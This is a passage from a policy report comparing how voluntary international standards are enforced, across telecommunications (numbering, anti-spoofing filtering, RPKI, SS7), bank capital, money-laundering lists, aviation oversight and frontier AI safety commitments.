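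The American government objected, and at the two countries' joint trade commission in April 2004, China agreed to suspend the requirement indefinitely. China could still promote WAPI as a voluntary standard, and it proposed the system to ISO and the IEC, whose members rejected it in 2006. The United States might have won a WTO complaint instead, since governments must normally base technical regulations on international standards. But the sardines dispute had taken more than two years, and manufacturers had only weeks until the Chinese deadline.

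### Why the results differed

In the game with two rival designs, neither country gained from a mismatch. That was roughly the case in mobile telephony, where a common system let people use their phones across Europe and gave manufacturers a larger market. In colour television, however, France did gain from a mismatch, because incompatible sets protected French manufacturers from foreign competition. A better negotiating procedure at Oslo could not have removed that advantage.

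Companies shared patents in both cases, so patents do not clearly separate the two. Telefunken and CSF, the French electronics company behind SECAM, had a cross-licensing agreement that let each use the other's patents. For GSM, Temple writes that cross-licensing effectively shared the technology among the main European suppliers. Sharing allowed patent owners to earn fees from two rival systems in television, while in mobile telephony it let several manufacturers supply the same system.

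Timing mattered because companies and ministers had already invested money and prestige in rival colour television designs by the time of the Vienna meeting. Sets already owned by European viewers were not the obstacle, since Brown put the number of PAL and SECAM receivers in 1966 at perhaps a few hundred, all experimental. The mobile committee began work five years before it settled the design, and France and West Germany were developing the system together for much of that time.

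Launch dates hastened the split in colour television but discouraged one in mobile telephony. West Germany and Britain had each planned to start their own colour service in autumn 1967, which left no time for the year of tests on SECAM IV that France proposed. The GSM operators shared a launch date, so an operator that waited for a different design would have fallen behind the others.

Legal support may have been partly a result of agreement. The Common Market already existed in 1965, but France and West Germany were very unlikely to agree on a law imposing one colour system on both. By 1987 the heads of state had endorsed GSM, and the directive protected a choice their governments had already made. It probably made that choice harder to reverse, but one success and one failure are too few to show whether the operators would have kept to GSM without the directive.

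## Do voluntary security standards in telecommunications hold as well as standards for connection?

If an operator had left GSM for its own design, its phones would not have worked on any other network. But a network that neglects a security standard can usually still carry its customers' calls and web traffic, and the harm often falls on people elsewhere. Telephone and internet companies follow voluntary standards of both kinds on the same networks, so comparing the two gives some idea of how much the threat of losing connection helps a standard last.

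### Telephone numbers

The numbering plan in Recommendation E.164 lets people dial a telephone number from any country. An international number has at most 15 digits and begins with a one- to three-digit code, which usually stands for a country. According to ITU's *The international public telecommunication numbering plan* (2026), the current edition covers eight categories of numbers, including those for satellite services and connected machines, and specifies how to analyse the digits to route a call.

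Suppose a Kenyan carrier gave its customers numbers beginning with 44, the British code, instead of Kenya's 254. Exchanges abroad would send calls to those customers to Britain, so the customers would receive no international calls until the carrier changed the numbers back. No regulator would have to act. The carrier couldn't solve the problem by getting a foreign carrier to treat 44 as Kenya's code, because that carrier could then no longer connect its own customers' calls to Britain.

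Nobody seems to publish a compliance rate for the E.164 numbering plan, but international calls could hardly go through as they do if carriers ignored it. The plan has also lasted through several revisions since it replaced an earlier one, E.163, according to the ITU's list of editions.

The part of the plan that covers the caller's displayed number lacks this protection. The network routes a call by the number dialed, so a caller who displays somebody else's number still gets through.

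### Forged addresses on the internet

Internet traffic has a similar weakness. Each packet of data carries the addresses of its sender and its destination, but routers need only the destination to deliver it. Attackers can put a false sender address on the traffic they use to overwhelm a website, which makes the traffic hard to trace.

The internet consists of about 79,000 separately run networks, according to the *IPv4 Routing Table Report* (2026) from APNIC, the address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Since 2000, the internet's engineers have recommended in Best Current Practice 38 (BCP 38) that each network check outgoing packets and discard any whose sender's address does not belong to that network.

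*Network Hygiene, Incentives, and Regulation* (Luckie, Beverly and colleagues, 2019) points out that a network that filters in this way protects everyone else but receives as much forged traffic as before. Because the work benefits only others, this is a defection problem like the tariff game, except that the victim usually can't tell which network let the traffic out and so can't retaliate.

Their Spoofer project, at the research centre CAIDA in San Diego, relies on volunteers who install a test program. The program sends packets with false sender addresses to the project's servers, and if they arrive, the volunteer's network has not filtered them. Home routers often rewrite the addresses, which hides whether the network would have filtered them, so the fairest comparison over time leaves out tests from behind such routers. The latest figures come from CAIDA's *State of IP Spoofing*, which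 covers twelve months of tests. All figures are for IPv4, the older and still widely used form of internet address.

| Period | Tested networks that let some forged packets out | Tested address blocks that did |
|---|---|---|
| One week in May 2006 | 20.4% | 18.3% |
| Year to August 2019 | 30.5% | 14.9% |
| Latest twelve months | 26.0% | 15.3% |

The two measures moved in opposite directions, so they show no clear trend over twenty years. The 2006 figure for networks may be too low, because a network counts as failing if even one of its blocks fails, and a week of tests finds fewer failures than a year of tests. In July 2013, the project estimated that about 25% of networks failed (Internet Society, 2013).

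The latest sample has only 777 networks, about 1% of the total, and its volunteers probably care more about security than most people. The test can also miss failures. *Martians Among Us* (2025) used route-tracing data from 2017 to 2023 to look for packets with sender addresses that are reserved for private use and should never appear on the public internet. More than 13,000 networks passed them on, and Spoofer had classed about 63% of the non-filtering networks as safe. CAIDA's 26% could well be an underestimate, although passing on private addresses doesn't prove that a network would let through other forged ones.

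Even so, about three-quarters of the tested networks filter as BCP 38 recommends. If the same share of carriers followed a numbering plan, most calls would connect. Filtering at that rate gives much less protection, because an attacker can work from a network that doesn't filter.

Luckie and colleagues tried to raise the share by sending 1,877 private emails to networks that had failed the test. When they stopped, the number of repairs did not drop. From April 2018 they also named failing networks each month on operators' mailing lists, and repairs rose from 10.6 to 21.5 a month. Some of that rise may reflect extra testing, since the emails seem to have prompted operators to run the program themselves. Over about three years, the researchers found repairs in 352 address blocks and no sign of repairs in 4,480 others.

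Promising to filter out traffic with forged source addresses made little visible difference to whether networks did it. By August 2019, 159 of the 205 members of MANRS (Mutually Agreed Norms for Routing Security), a voluntary programme run by the Internet Society, had made that promise. New members submit a result from Spoofer, which tests for this filtering, when they join. Only 11 of 99 networks failed in tests that members had probably run themselves, but 25% of members' networks failed when the tests were more likely run by visitors, compared with 22% of networks in general. The comparison is a little unfair to MANRS, because about a fifth of its members had not promised to filter.

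### False claims to routes

Networks also announce to their neighbours which addresses they can reach, and the neighbours pass these announcements on. The protocol does not check whether a network is entitled to the addresses it announces, so a mistake or a deliberate false claim can divert other people's traffic.

The Resource Public Key Infrastructure (RPKI) adds such a check. It was first specified in 2012, according to *The Fault in Our Drafts* (2026). The holder of a block of addresses signs a record that names the network allowed to announce it, and other networks compare announcements with these records. According to *Beyond the Next Hop* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026), an announcement is valid if it matches a record, invalid if records cover the addresses but none matches, and unknown if no record covers them. Each network decides for itself whether to reject invalid announcements.

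Signing mainly protects the signer. Rejecting invalid routes protects a network's own customers as well as the rightful holder of the addresses, but a faulty record can make the network cut off a legitimate destination. *ImpROV*, by Li, Li and Chung, found that traffic from a network that rejects invalid routes can still be misrouted if a later network on the path doesn't reject them.

Signing has grown quickly. In APNIC's report for 14 February 2026, 59% of about 1.03 million IPv4 routes had a valid signature, and by 20 June the share was 67%. Much of that rise probably came from China. *China Rolls out the ROAs*, by the network analysis company Kentik, reports that the signed share of Chinese routes rose from 4% to 81% between April and July 2026, after the national registry published records for the country's large carriers. The registry added nearly 94,000 authorisations over those months,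 while the number of validly signed routes worldwide rose by about 91,000 between February and June. The units and dates differ, but a single registry seems to have had a very large effect.

Far fewer networks reject invalid routes. *Routing security in APAC* (Hermoso, 2026) puts the figure at 26.6% of measurement points worldwide, 61.3% in the North American registry's region, and 13.2% in Asia and the Pacific.

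*RScope* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gets a lower figure by counting networks. The researchers announce a route to their own addresses, then give selected validators a record that makes the route invalid. If a network can no longer reach those addresses, either it or a carrier it depends on has rejected the route. Timing helps to distinguish the two cases, because networks that rely on the same carrier lose contact at the same moment. Of 21,827 networks measured since May 2025, 2,942 (13%) were protected, and only 1,127 (5%) did the checking themselves. *RScope* also states that about 74% of the 5,000 largest networks do their own checking. That would be about 3,700 networks, which is inconsistent with a total of 1,127.

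Tian and colleagues looked instead at where traffic goes. Between April and July 2026 they sent 169.5 million probes from 1,811 networks towards addresses with invalid announcements. Where a legitimate route was also available, fewer than 10% of probes went only towards the invalid origin, compared with about a quarter where there was no alternative. The study covers only IPv6, the newer form of address, and 95% of the probes in one round had gaps in the recorded path. When a probe avoids an invalid route, the data don't show which network along the way rejected that route.

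### Signalling between telephone networks

SS7 (Signalling System No. 7) carries the instructions that telephone networks exchange to set up calls, deliver text messages and locate customers who are travelling. Engineers designed it for a small group of carriers that trusted one another. Without extra protection, an outsider who gains access can use it to track people or intercept their messages, including the codes banks send by text.

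The GSMA issues guidance on monitoring SS7 traffic and blocking suspicious messages, but GSMA's *Interworking Security* marks these documents "Members only", so customers and researchers can't compare an operator's practice with the guidance. Some operators also lease their signalling addresses to other companies, which makes it harder to know who is sending messages. GSMA's *SS7* describes a code of conduct for this leasing, under which companies declare their own compliance.

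The operator pays for signalling protection, which benefits its own customers and the banks that send them codes. That gives it a stronger commercial reason to act than BCP 38 offers. Maxwell argued in a 2019 GSMA presentation, *Interconnect Signalling Security*, that protecting customers also protects the operator's brand and reduces fraud. But customers can rarely tell which operators are better protected, so they can't easily reward them.

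The figures on adoption are poor. ITU's *Technical report on SS7 vulnerabilities and mitigation measures*, also from 2019, found that some of the operators surveyed had not heard of the recommended measures, and that fewer than 10% of those that had were using them. An undated survey commissioned by a network security company, and described by the trade website Commsrisk, was more favourable, finding that a third of mobile operators failed to comply with the GSMA's monitoring guidelines. The surveys may have asked about different measures, and both relied on operators' own reports. A 2025 headline in Mobile Europe reported that a single operator, stc, had reached full compliance with the GSMA's signalling rules. There seems to be no public measurement of SS7 protection in 2025 or 2026 comparable to those for the internet.

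### Did route security spread further than address filtering?

The answer depends on what one counts.

| Practice | Who gains most | Adoption |
|---|---|---|
| Filtering forged packets on the way out | Other networks | 74% of tested networks, latest twelve months |
| Signing routes | The holder of the addresses | 67% of IPv4 routes, June 2026 |
| Rejecting invalid routes | The network's customers and the holders of addresses | 5% of measured networks by themselves, 13% including those that a carrier protects |
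| Protecting SS7 | The operator's customers and their banks | No recent independent figure |

Far more networks filter addresses than validate routes. But route signing has grown from nothing since 2012, while filtering has hardly changed since 2006. Route validation also achieves more with fewer participants. Kentik found that invalid routes rarely reach more than a third of the internet, because many of the largest networks reject them. When a large network does so, it also protects the smaller networks that depend on it. In the *RScope* measurements, 94 networks lost contact at once when the American carrier Comcast rejected the test route.

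Forged packets are harder to stop in the middle of the internet. A small network may buy service from two carriers and send packets through one with source addresses that only the other knows about, so a carrier that filters strictly could block legitimate traffic. Filtering works best close to the sender, so thousands of separate companies have to do it.

Large networks also increasingly require route security. In February 2026 the international carrier Sparkle began rejecting invalid routes, as Bell Canada and Deutsche Telekom already did, according to IPinfo's *RPKI Adoption Is Accelerating*. *Routing Security Update* (Gorman, 2026), a presentation by the North American registry, lists "service provider requirements" and education as reasons for the growth in signing, but does not say how much each contributed. Such requirements are easy to check because the signed records are public,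 whereas nobody can confirm from outside that a network filters forged addresses.

Because large carriers reject invalid routes, RPKI has a penalty somewhat like the one built into the numbering plan. Kentik reports that when North Korea introduced signed records, an error in one cut the whole country off from the internet. But a route with no record counts as unknown, and carriers that reject only invalid routes still accept it, so their policy doesn't force anyone to sign records.

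Visible failures probably mattered less than one might expect. China Telecom was involved in several well-known routing errors between 2010 and 2019 and joined MANRS in late 2020. Kentik knows of no major leak involving a Chinese carrier since then, yet almost none of China's routes were signed until April 2026. Embarrassment may have led the company to improve its own safeguards, but it didn't lead quickly to signing. Attacks with forged addresses also make headlines, but they seldom embarrass the network that let the packets out.

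The effect of official pressure is hard to assess. China's rapid change shows what a national registry can do on behalf of many companies, though Kentik doesn't say whether the government ordered it. Luckie and colleagues studied a US science-funding programme that encouraged applicants to adopt BCP 38, the address-filtering standard, and found no observable effect among 22 grants. They also heard secondhand that the US government had dropped filtering from a draft purchasing requirement after cloud companies said it was too hard.

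### Cost, old equipment or lack of skill?

Within RPKI, signing spread before the rejection of invalid routes. Hermoso writes that operators sign early because the risk is low and the tools are good, but put off rejecting invalid routes because they fear losing legitimate traffic and have older internal systems. This fits the explanation that operators adopt easier, less risky steps first. But signing also benefits the operator more directly than rejecting invalid routes does, so the comparison can't separate the effect of ease and low risk from that of self-interest.

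Self-interest is clearly not enough to make networks filter. Networks can protect their own machines by blocking incoming packets forged to look as if they came from inside. In the year to August 2019, 67% of tested networks failed to do this in at least one place, more than twice the share that let forged packets out. If companies neglected outgoing filtering only because it benefits strangers, they should have done better at incoming filtering.

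Technical difficulty explains only part of the gap. Luckie and colleagues found 438 tested networks with a single provider, which could filter their traffic with little risk of blocking legitimate packets. Of these networks, 21.5% still let forged packets out, compared with 25.2% of all tested networks. Older address blocks were no more likely to let forged packets out than newer ones. This is only weak evidence that old equipment isn't to blame, because a company can use new routers with old addresses.

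The evidence on skill is mixed. In a 2017 survey of 84 operators, many lacked the knowledge and time to maintain filters. Brazil offered its operators training, and the share of its failing networks that made repairs rose from 21% to 31% after the public emails began. The US share rose from 16% to 24%, about the same proportional gain, so the Brazilian training had no obvious additional effect.

In an experiment reported in *Understanding Route Origin Validation (ROV) Deployment in the Real World*, Qin, Chen and colleagues notified operators about gaps in route validation. None of the messages had a significant effect, which suggests that ignorance of the gaps was not the main obstacle. The operators they surveyed gave economic and technical reasons for the gaps. About 75% of the European operators in the ITU's SS7 survey also cited cost, but a company that has not protected its customers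 might well rather cite cost than admit that security was a low priority.

Luckie and colleagues think the remaining networks will probably start filtering only if manufacturers sell equipment with filtering already switched on. An operator would then have to switch it off to let forged packets out. This could work whether the obstacle is cost, lack of skill or indifference, but it wouldn't affect routers already in use.

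## What has taken the place of a court in banking, anti-money-laundering and aviation standards?

A bank with too little capital to absorb its losses can go on serving customers for years, much as a network can carry traffic while it lets out forged packets. If the bank fails, taxpayers and other banks, sometimes in other countries, bear part of the cost. Lax checks on money laundering and on airlines also harm people abroad. All three fields have international standards, and any pressure to follow them comes mostly from outside the courts.

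### Bank capital and peer review

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which the central banks of a group of rich countries set up in 1974, agrees on how much capital banks should have. Capital is the part of a bank's funding that comes from its shareholders, who bear the first losses. The Basel Committee's *Governors and Heads of Supervision welcome progress to implement Basel III* (2026) states that the committee's decisions "have no legal force". Each member writes the standards into its own law, and its supervisors enforce that law against banks.

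Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026) argues that the Basel standards were not voluntary in practice. This is true for a bank in Frankfurt, which must obey the rules that apply there, but not for governments, which nobody can force to adopt a standard on time or in full.

The standards set a basic minimum for a bank's capital of 8% of its risk-weighted assets. Large banks may use their own models to estimate the risk, which gives them a reason to build optimistic models. If a bank has risk-weighted assets of €100 billion under the standard weights but €60 billion under its own model, using the model cuts its minimum capital from €8 billion to €4.8 billion. The final part of Basel III, the package that followed the 2008 financial crisis, added an output floor, under which the modelled total can't fall below 72.5% of the standard one. This bank would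 then need €5.8 billion.

In banking, regulators from other Basel Committee member countries compare each member's rules with the committee's standards and publicly grade them as compliant, largely compliant, materially non-compliant or non-compliant. According to the committee, they have reviewed every member's rules on risk-based capital, liquidity, stable funding and large exposures. Crowdfund Insider's *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio* (2025) reports that they rated the United Kingdom largely compliant on stable funding and large exposures. In December 2014 they rated American capital rules largely compliant but the European Union's materially non-compliant, partly because the EU let banks hold less capital against loans to small businesses and against some derivatives. The EU kept both exceptions and suffered no penalty.

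Peer review has corrected many smaller faults. According to Risk.net's *Basel members make progress on regulatory alignment*, reviewers found 98 flaws in national rules and regulators dealt with most of them, though some countries were slow.

The final package is a harder test. The Committee published it between 2017 and 2019 and set a starting date of 1 January 2023. By the end of September 2025, the new credit-risk rules and the output floor were in force in about 80% of the 27 member jurisdictions, but the new market-risk rules, which cover losses on trading, were in force in fewer than 40%. Those figures count every jurisdiction equally, and the jurisdictions without the market-risk rules included the United States, the EU and the United Kingdom, which have many of the world's largest trading banks.

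Reviews of the final package began only in 2025. The Committee expects to publish its first reports on the EU and the United States in the second quarter of 2027, so both will have made their main decisions about delay long before they are graded.

### How Washington, London and Brussels delayed the final package

American regulators proposed their version of the international standard in 2023. It would have raised large banks' capital requirements by up to 20%, according to the Hungarian news site Portfolio's *Lazít a Fed* (2026). The draft also departed from the international text, and it failed because Congress, the banks and some Federal Reserve governors opposed it, according to Mayer Brown's *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026).

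On 19 March 2026 the regulators proposed a replacement. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies request comment on proposals to modernize the regulatory capital framework* (2026) forecasts that overall capital would "modestly decrease" but stay well above its pre-crisis level. Portfolio puts the cut for the largest banks at about 5%.

Michael Barr, the only governor to vote against the proposals, counted more than 20 material ways in which they fall below the Basel standard and feared a "race to the bottom", according to the trade site Banking Dive. In his dissent (Federal Reserve, 2026), he objected in particular to weakening the market-risk rules. *Courting Crisis*, by Kress and others, also argues that the proposals would substantially weaken the rules for the largest banks.

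The Federal Reserve (2026) published a statement in favour the same day. It replied that the biggest deviation from Basel III raises capital requirements, because American banks could no longer use their own models for credit risk. It added that if the Committee demanded "blind adherence", the United States should question its membership. The forecast of a modest decrease doesn't settle this argument, because it compares the proposals with existing American rules, not with Basel III.

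Portfolio reports that Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December 2026 that she expected final rules before the end of the year. The international starting date had passed almost four years earlier. *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework* (EconoTimes, 2026) covers the same testimony.

Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority, part of the Bank of England, had planned to implement Basel 3.1 in mid-2025 and then in January 2026. In January 2025 it moved the date to January 2027, citing competitiveness, growth and "current uncertainty" over the timetable in the United States (quoted in Global Trade Review, *UK regulator delays implementation of Basel 3.1*). GlobalCapital's *UK is wise to be a follower on regulation* quotes the Bank's explanation that it was waiting for clarity in other jurisdictions. Banks' own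 market-risk models will not have to meet the new rules until January 2028. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *PS1/26* (2026) confirms adjustments that prevent the package from raising overall capital requirements for lending to small businesses and infrastructure.

The EU has applied all of Basel III except the market-risk rules since January 2025, according to the European Commission's *Commission adopts temporary adjustments to Basel III Market Risk Rules*. EU law allows the Commission to postpone or soften those rules if other jurisdictions deviate significantly from them. The Commission did so in 2024, when the United States had no clear timetable, and again in June 2025, citing further delays in "some major global jurisdictions" (European Commission, 2025).

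That used up the two years of postponement the law allows. In June 2026 the Commission therefore adopted temporary relief. It would apply from January 2027, when the rules were due to start, until the end of 2029, unless the European Parliament or the member states' Council objected. The memorandum to the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Regulation (EU) No 575/2013* (2026) mentions delays and deviations in the United Kingdom and the United States.

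The relief includes an optional multiplier that offsets any increase in a bank's market-risk requirement. The European Banking Authority had estimated an average rise of about 30%, and up to 80% for some banks, according to the financial news site Mondo Visione. The EU can thus bring the rules into force on schedule while sparing its banks most of the effect for three years.

The output floor may be next. In May 2026, Wilkes wrote in *Europe's next chore* that the American rejection of the floor left the EU with difficult decisions. In July, the European Commission said in its *Questions and answers on the Report on the competitiveness* that it would assess the floor's impact, "like other jurisdictions". Arthur Cox expects formal proposals on the floor to follow, according to its *Commission communication on the competitiveness of the banking sector*.

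British authorities cited the United States, and EU authorities cited both countries. The American arguments of March 2026 were mostly about domestic concerns, such as the cost of credit to households and businesses, so the influence seems to have been mainly from the United States on Britain and the EU. Some of the delay might have happened anyway, because European and British banks also wanted lower requirements and the American example gave their governments a convenient reason.

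In the tariff game, the fear of losing a partner's cooperation deters cheating. Here the partners openly reduced their cooperation, but this did little harm to American banks and gave Washington little reason to change course. The standard became weaker in Europe too. It has not collapsed, since most members apply most of the package, but the requirements that were most expensive for large trading banks have been weakened most.

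### The money-laundering grey list

The G7 governments founded the Financial Action Task Force (FATF) in 1989. Under its 40 Recommendations, states should, among other things, criminalize money laundering and terrorist financing, require banks to identify their customers, and ensure that investigators can find out who owns a company. The Recommendations are not a treaty, but more than 200 jurisdictions have committed to them, most through regional bodies.

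In a mutual evaluation, assessors from other countries rate a state's laws against each Recommendation and rate how well its system works in practice, for instance whether prosecutors win convictions and confiscate money. A state with poor results gets time to improve, after which the FATF may put it on one of two public lists. According to the Maltese news site BusinessNow.mt, the grey list covers countries that are working with the FATF to correct their deficiencies, and the black list covers high-risk countries that are not.

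Grey-listing carries no fine, and the FATF does not ask banks to apply stricter checks to every customer from a listed country. Many do so anyway, or stop dealing with the country's banks. Investment International's *Malta faces serious harm if greylisted by imminent FATF decision* identifies this "de-risking" as one of the first likely effects. A large foreign bank earns little from handling a small country's payments and risks heavy fines at home if some of the money proves to be criminal, so dropping the business can cost less than checking it.

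Researchers have measured the effect in several ways.

| Study | What it measured | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Analysis of SWIFT payment messages, 2004 to 2014 | Payments to and from listed countries | Payments received fell by up to 10%; no fall in payments sent |
| Analysis of bank data, 2010 to 2015 | Cross-border liabilities | Fell by about 16% |
| International Monetary Fund working paper, 2021 | Capital inflows | Fell by 7.6% of GDP on average |
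| Inter-American Development Bank paper | Banking and capital inflows | Fell by 1.3 to 2.6% of quarterly GDP |
| Kudrle, 2009 | Banking investment in tax havens, some of them on international blacklists | No substantial or consistent effect |

The first three results appear in White & Case's *The Economic Impact of FATF Grey-Listing*. The 2021 paper is Kida and Paetzold's *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, and the fourth row comes from *Do Warnings Change Behavior?*. Kudrle's *Did Blacklisting Hurt the Tax Havens?* doesn't directly contradict the other results, because it examined earlier lists, including one on tax, and a haven's customers may not mind a reputation for secrecy.

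Countries that reach the grey list often have other problems that drive investors away, and a simple comparison would attribute the effects of those problems to the list. *Do Warnings Change Behavior?* addresses this partly by comparing flows just before and just after the FATF publishes its decisions. Inflows drop by 1.2 to 1.4 percentage points at publication. This is good evidence that the announcement itself matters, although the method would miss any money that left earlier because investors expected the listing. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain because the paper's main estimates are at most about a third of the size of Kida and Paetzold's. None of the figures separates legitimate money from illicit money, so part of the drop could be illicit money that the listing was meant to deter.

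Listing also seems to change laws. The political scientist Julia Morse found in *Blacklists, Market Enforcement, and the Global Regime to Combat Terrorist Financing* (2019) that listed countries criminalized terrorist financing sooner than unlisted countries.

However, a new law may change little in practice. For *Global Shell Games*, Findley, Nielson and Sharman posed as customers and emailed thousands of company-formation firms in more than 180 countries, asking for a company whose owner nobody could trace. FATF standards require such firms to identify their customers, but nearly half of those that replied did not ask for proper identification. Firms in tax havens, which had been under heavy pressure to comply, followed the standard more often than firms in rich countries such as the United States.

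The grey list has included some of the FATF's own members, such as Iceland, Türkiye and South Africa. In 2021 the FATF also added Malta, an EU country. In 2016 assessors gave the United States the lowest possible rating on the transparency of company ownership, but its other ratings were good enough to keep it off the list. Even if the FATF had listed it, foreign banks could hardly have stopped dealing with American ones, because so much of the world's trade is in dollars.

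### Aviation standards and access to airports

Aviation standards have a firmer legal basis. Under the Chicago Convention of 1944, the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, adopts standards on matters such as pilots' licences, aircraft maintenance and air traffic control. But Article 38 lets a state depart from a standard if it finds compliance impracticable or considers a different practice necessary. The state must notify ICAO, which informs the other members. The convention allows no departures from the rules of the air over the high seas, because aircraft from many countries share that airspace.

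Filing a difference protects a state from the charge that it broke the treaty, but under Article 33 other states need not recognise its licences and certificates of airworthiness unless the requirements behind them meet ICAO's minimum standards. If a certificate falls short, under Article 40 the aircraft may enter another country only with that country's permission.

ICAO has audited how its member states oversee aviation safety since 1999. The auditors check, among other things, whether a government has enough qualified inspectors and whether those inspectors follow up on the faults they find. ICAO publishes scores and warns other states when it finds a significant safety concern. It can't ground an airline, so each government decides what to do about a warning.

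Since 1992 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has made its own assessments of whether countries oversee their airlines in line with ICAO standards. It assesses countries whose airlines fly to the United States or want to. If a country fails, the FAA places it in Category 2. The country's airlines may keep their existing flights to the United States but can't add new ones, and US airlines can't sell seats on those carriers' planes under US flight numbers. Like the caps on telephone settlement rates, this works through access to the American market.

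The FAA rated Mexico Category 2 from May 2021 to September 2023. During that time, Mexican airlines could not add routes to the United States, though American airlines could still add routes to Mexico. Because the FAA rates the national authority and not individual airlines, even a well-run airline is restricted when its government falls short, which gives it good reason to demand better inspectors at home.

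The American decision can differ from ICAO's for years, as it did for Thailand. ICAO announced a significant safety concern about Thailand in June 2015, and the FAA downgraded the country that December. ICAO withdrew its warning in October 2017, but the FAA did not restore Thailand's top rating until April 2025. The two bodies assess different things, and Thai oversight may still have had faults. But a Thai airline that wanted to fly to Los Angeles needed the FAA's approval, regardless of ICAO's position.

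### Who bears the cost of a departure?

| | Bank capital | Money laundering | Aviation safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who monitors | Regulators from other members | Assessors from other countries | ICAO auditors and, separately, the FAA |
| Who imposes a cost | National supervisors, on banks; almost nobody, on governments | Foreign banks and investors | Governments that control access to airports and airspace |
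| Do powerful members face it? | They receive grades but no penalty | Some rich members do, but the United States has largely escaped | ICAO audits them, but other states seldom restrict their airlines |

All three regimes have detailed monitoring, so monitoring alone can't explain why some governments respond more than others. A Mexican airline needs American routes, and a Maltese bank needs foreign banks to handle its payments. An American bank needs far less from regulators in London or Brussels, who would also hesitate to shut it out of their markets.

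Even the United States can lose other countries' trust, at least after a disaster. When a second Boeing 737 MAX crashed in March 2019, the FAA at first continued to treat the aircraft as safe. China grounded it the day after the crash, the EU did so a day later, and the United States followed on 13 March.

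## Which voluntary international standards cover frontier AI safety?

At the end of 2026, frontier AI has nothing comparable to the detailed international standards that aircraft regulators have built up over decades. Standards bodies have published documents on how a company should manage AI and how testers should measure a model's general abilities, but the main ones don't specify which dangerous capabilities are unacceptable. Companies and governments have addressed that question mostly through political commitments. People loosely call these standards too, though a commitment may be only a short text that a group of companies agreed to before a summit.

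### What the standards bodies have published

ISO/IEC 42001 describes a management system for AI. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) explains that management system standards cover how an organisation runs its processes to meet its quality objectives, and that risk management is only one part of this. A company that conforms to ISO/IEC 42001 has procedures for managing AI, but the standard does not limit what its models can do. A related standard, ISO/IEC 23894, applies ISO's general risk management guidance, ISO 31000, to AI.

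*Can we standardise the frontier of AI?*, by Roberts and Ziosi, reports that the ISO/IEC committee on AI has 45 participating countries and 25 observers. An outside certifier can check whether a company conforms to ISO/IEC 42001, and a customer can demand a certificate before signing a contract. Nobody publishes figures on who uses which standard. The experts Roberts and Ziosi interviewed knew of companies that had begun to use ISO/IEC 42001, but thought few companies used international AI standards in general. One reason they gave was that industry groups and government institutes publish similar documents, which leaves companies unsure which to follow.

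ITU Recommendation F.748.44, *Assessment criteria for foundation models* (2025), covers the benchmarking of foundation models, which are trained on broad data and which developers can adapt to many tasks. A study group approved it on 16 March 2025, less than two months after agreeing on the draft. Its table of contents lists requirements for understanding, generation, reasoning, knowledge, reliability and robustness. Without a common method, one laboratory might give a model 70% for reasoning and another 85% because they used different questions. But none of the six headings is about dangerous capabilities, and a government can't determine from even a reliable reasoning score whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon.

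In December 2025 the ITU approved F.748.77, a broader framework for assessing these models. CADE's *ITU publishes new standard for assessing AI foundation models* describes it as covering performance, reliability and security. Work has also begun on turning F.748.44 into a testing system. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that the state-backed China Academy of Information and Communications Technology leads this work, and that supporters launched an international project in Geneva in July 2026 to develop the system. A developer that ignores F.748.44 today faces no greater penalty from the ITU than a telephone carrier that ignored D.140 did.

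### Should standards bodies try to keep up with the frontier?

Roberts and Ziosi, two Oxford researchers, think international standards develop too slowly to keep up with AI models. They interviewed 50 people who write, use or compete with international AI standards, and used fairness in large language models as a case study. An ISO standard takes 18, 24 or 36 months to develop. A committee that started one in January 2024 would have finished between mid-2025 and the beginning of 2027, and developers would have replaced their models several times by then. Certificates may also go out of date quickly, because a model may change soon after a certifier approves it.

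Faster procedures exist, but they are still slow compared with AI development. They also allow less scrutiny, which makes it easier for companies to get the text they want. Wider participation can slow the work further, because newcomers reopen questions that the committee had nearly settled. Participation is also very unequal. One interviewee said that large technology companies pay people to work 80 hours a week on standards, while civil society experts struggle to find five hours. Some leading AI developers, such as OpenAI, were largely absent.

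Roberts and Ziosi therefore recommend that ISO, the IEC and the ITU concentrate on well-established, "trailing-edge" issues and on management processes. Industry groups and government AI institutes would write the detailed tests, as partners of the standards bodies.

They considered letting newer bodies take over entirely, as the Internet Engineering Task Force did with internet protocols. They rejected this because internet protocols connected companies' networks, whereas AI models from different companies have little need to connect with one another. Most AI safety standards are meant to limit harm to other people, so adopting them looks more like a defection problem, as with filtering forged packets, than a coordination problem.

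Fairness is an unusually difficult subject for an international standard, and Roberts and Ziosi don't present it as representative. Under an American rule of thumb, a group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most favoured group's. One interviewee said a standard based on this rule would be illegal to use in Britain. Governments would probably agree more easily that a model should not help someone make nerve gas, so the objection about conflicting values is weaker for severe risks. The objection about speed is at least as strong for those risks.

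### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments deal with severe risks directly. The British and South Korean governments announced them at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 with 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu. Nvidia, Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI joined in February 2025, according to MLex (2025).

AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) reproduces the text, in which each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France. The framework must define thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable, and explain how the company will keep risks below them and what it will do if a model reaches one. If no safeguard is sufficient, the company promises not to develop or deploy the model.

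Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own thresholds and should take advice from "trusted actors", including its home government where appropriate. Two companies could therefore keep the same commitment with very different limits. One might stop when a model gives a chemistry graduate significant help with a weapon, and another only when the model helps somebody with no training. The Seoul text is closer to instructions for writing a standard than to a standard, so an outsider can't calculate a single compliance rate for it.

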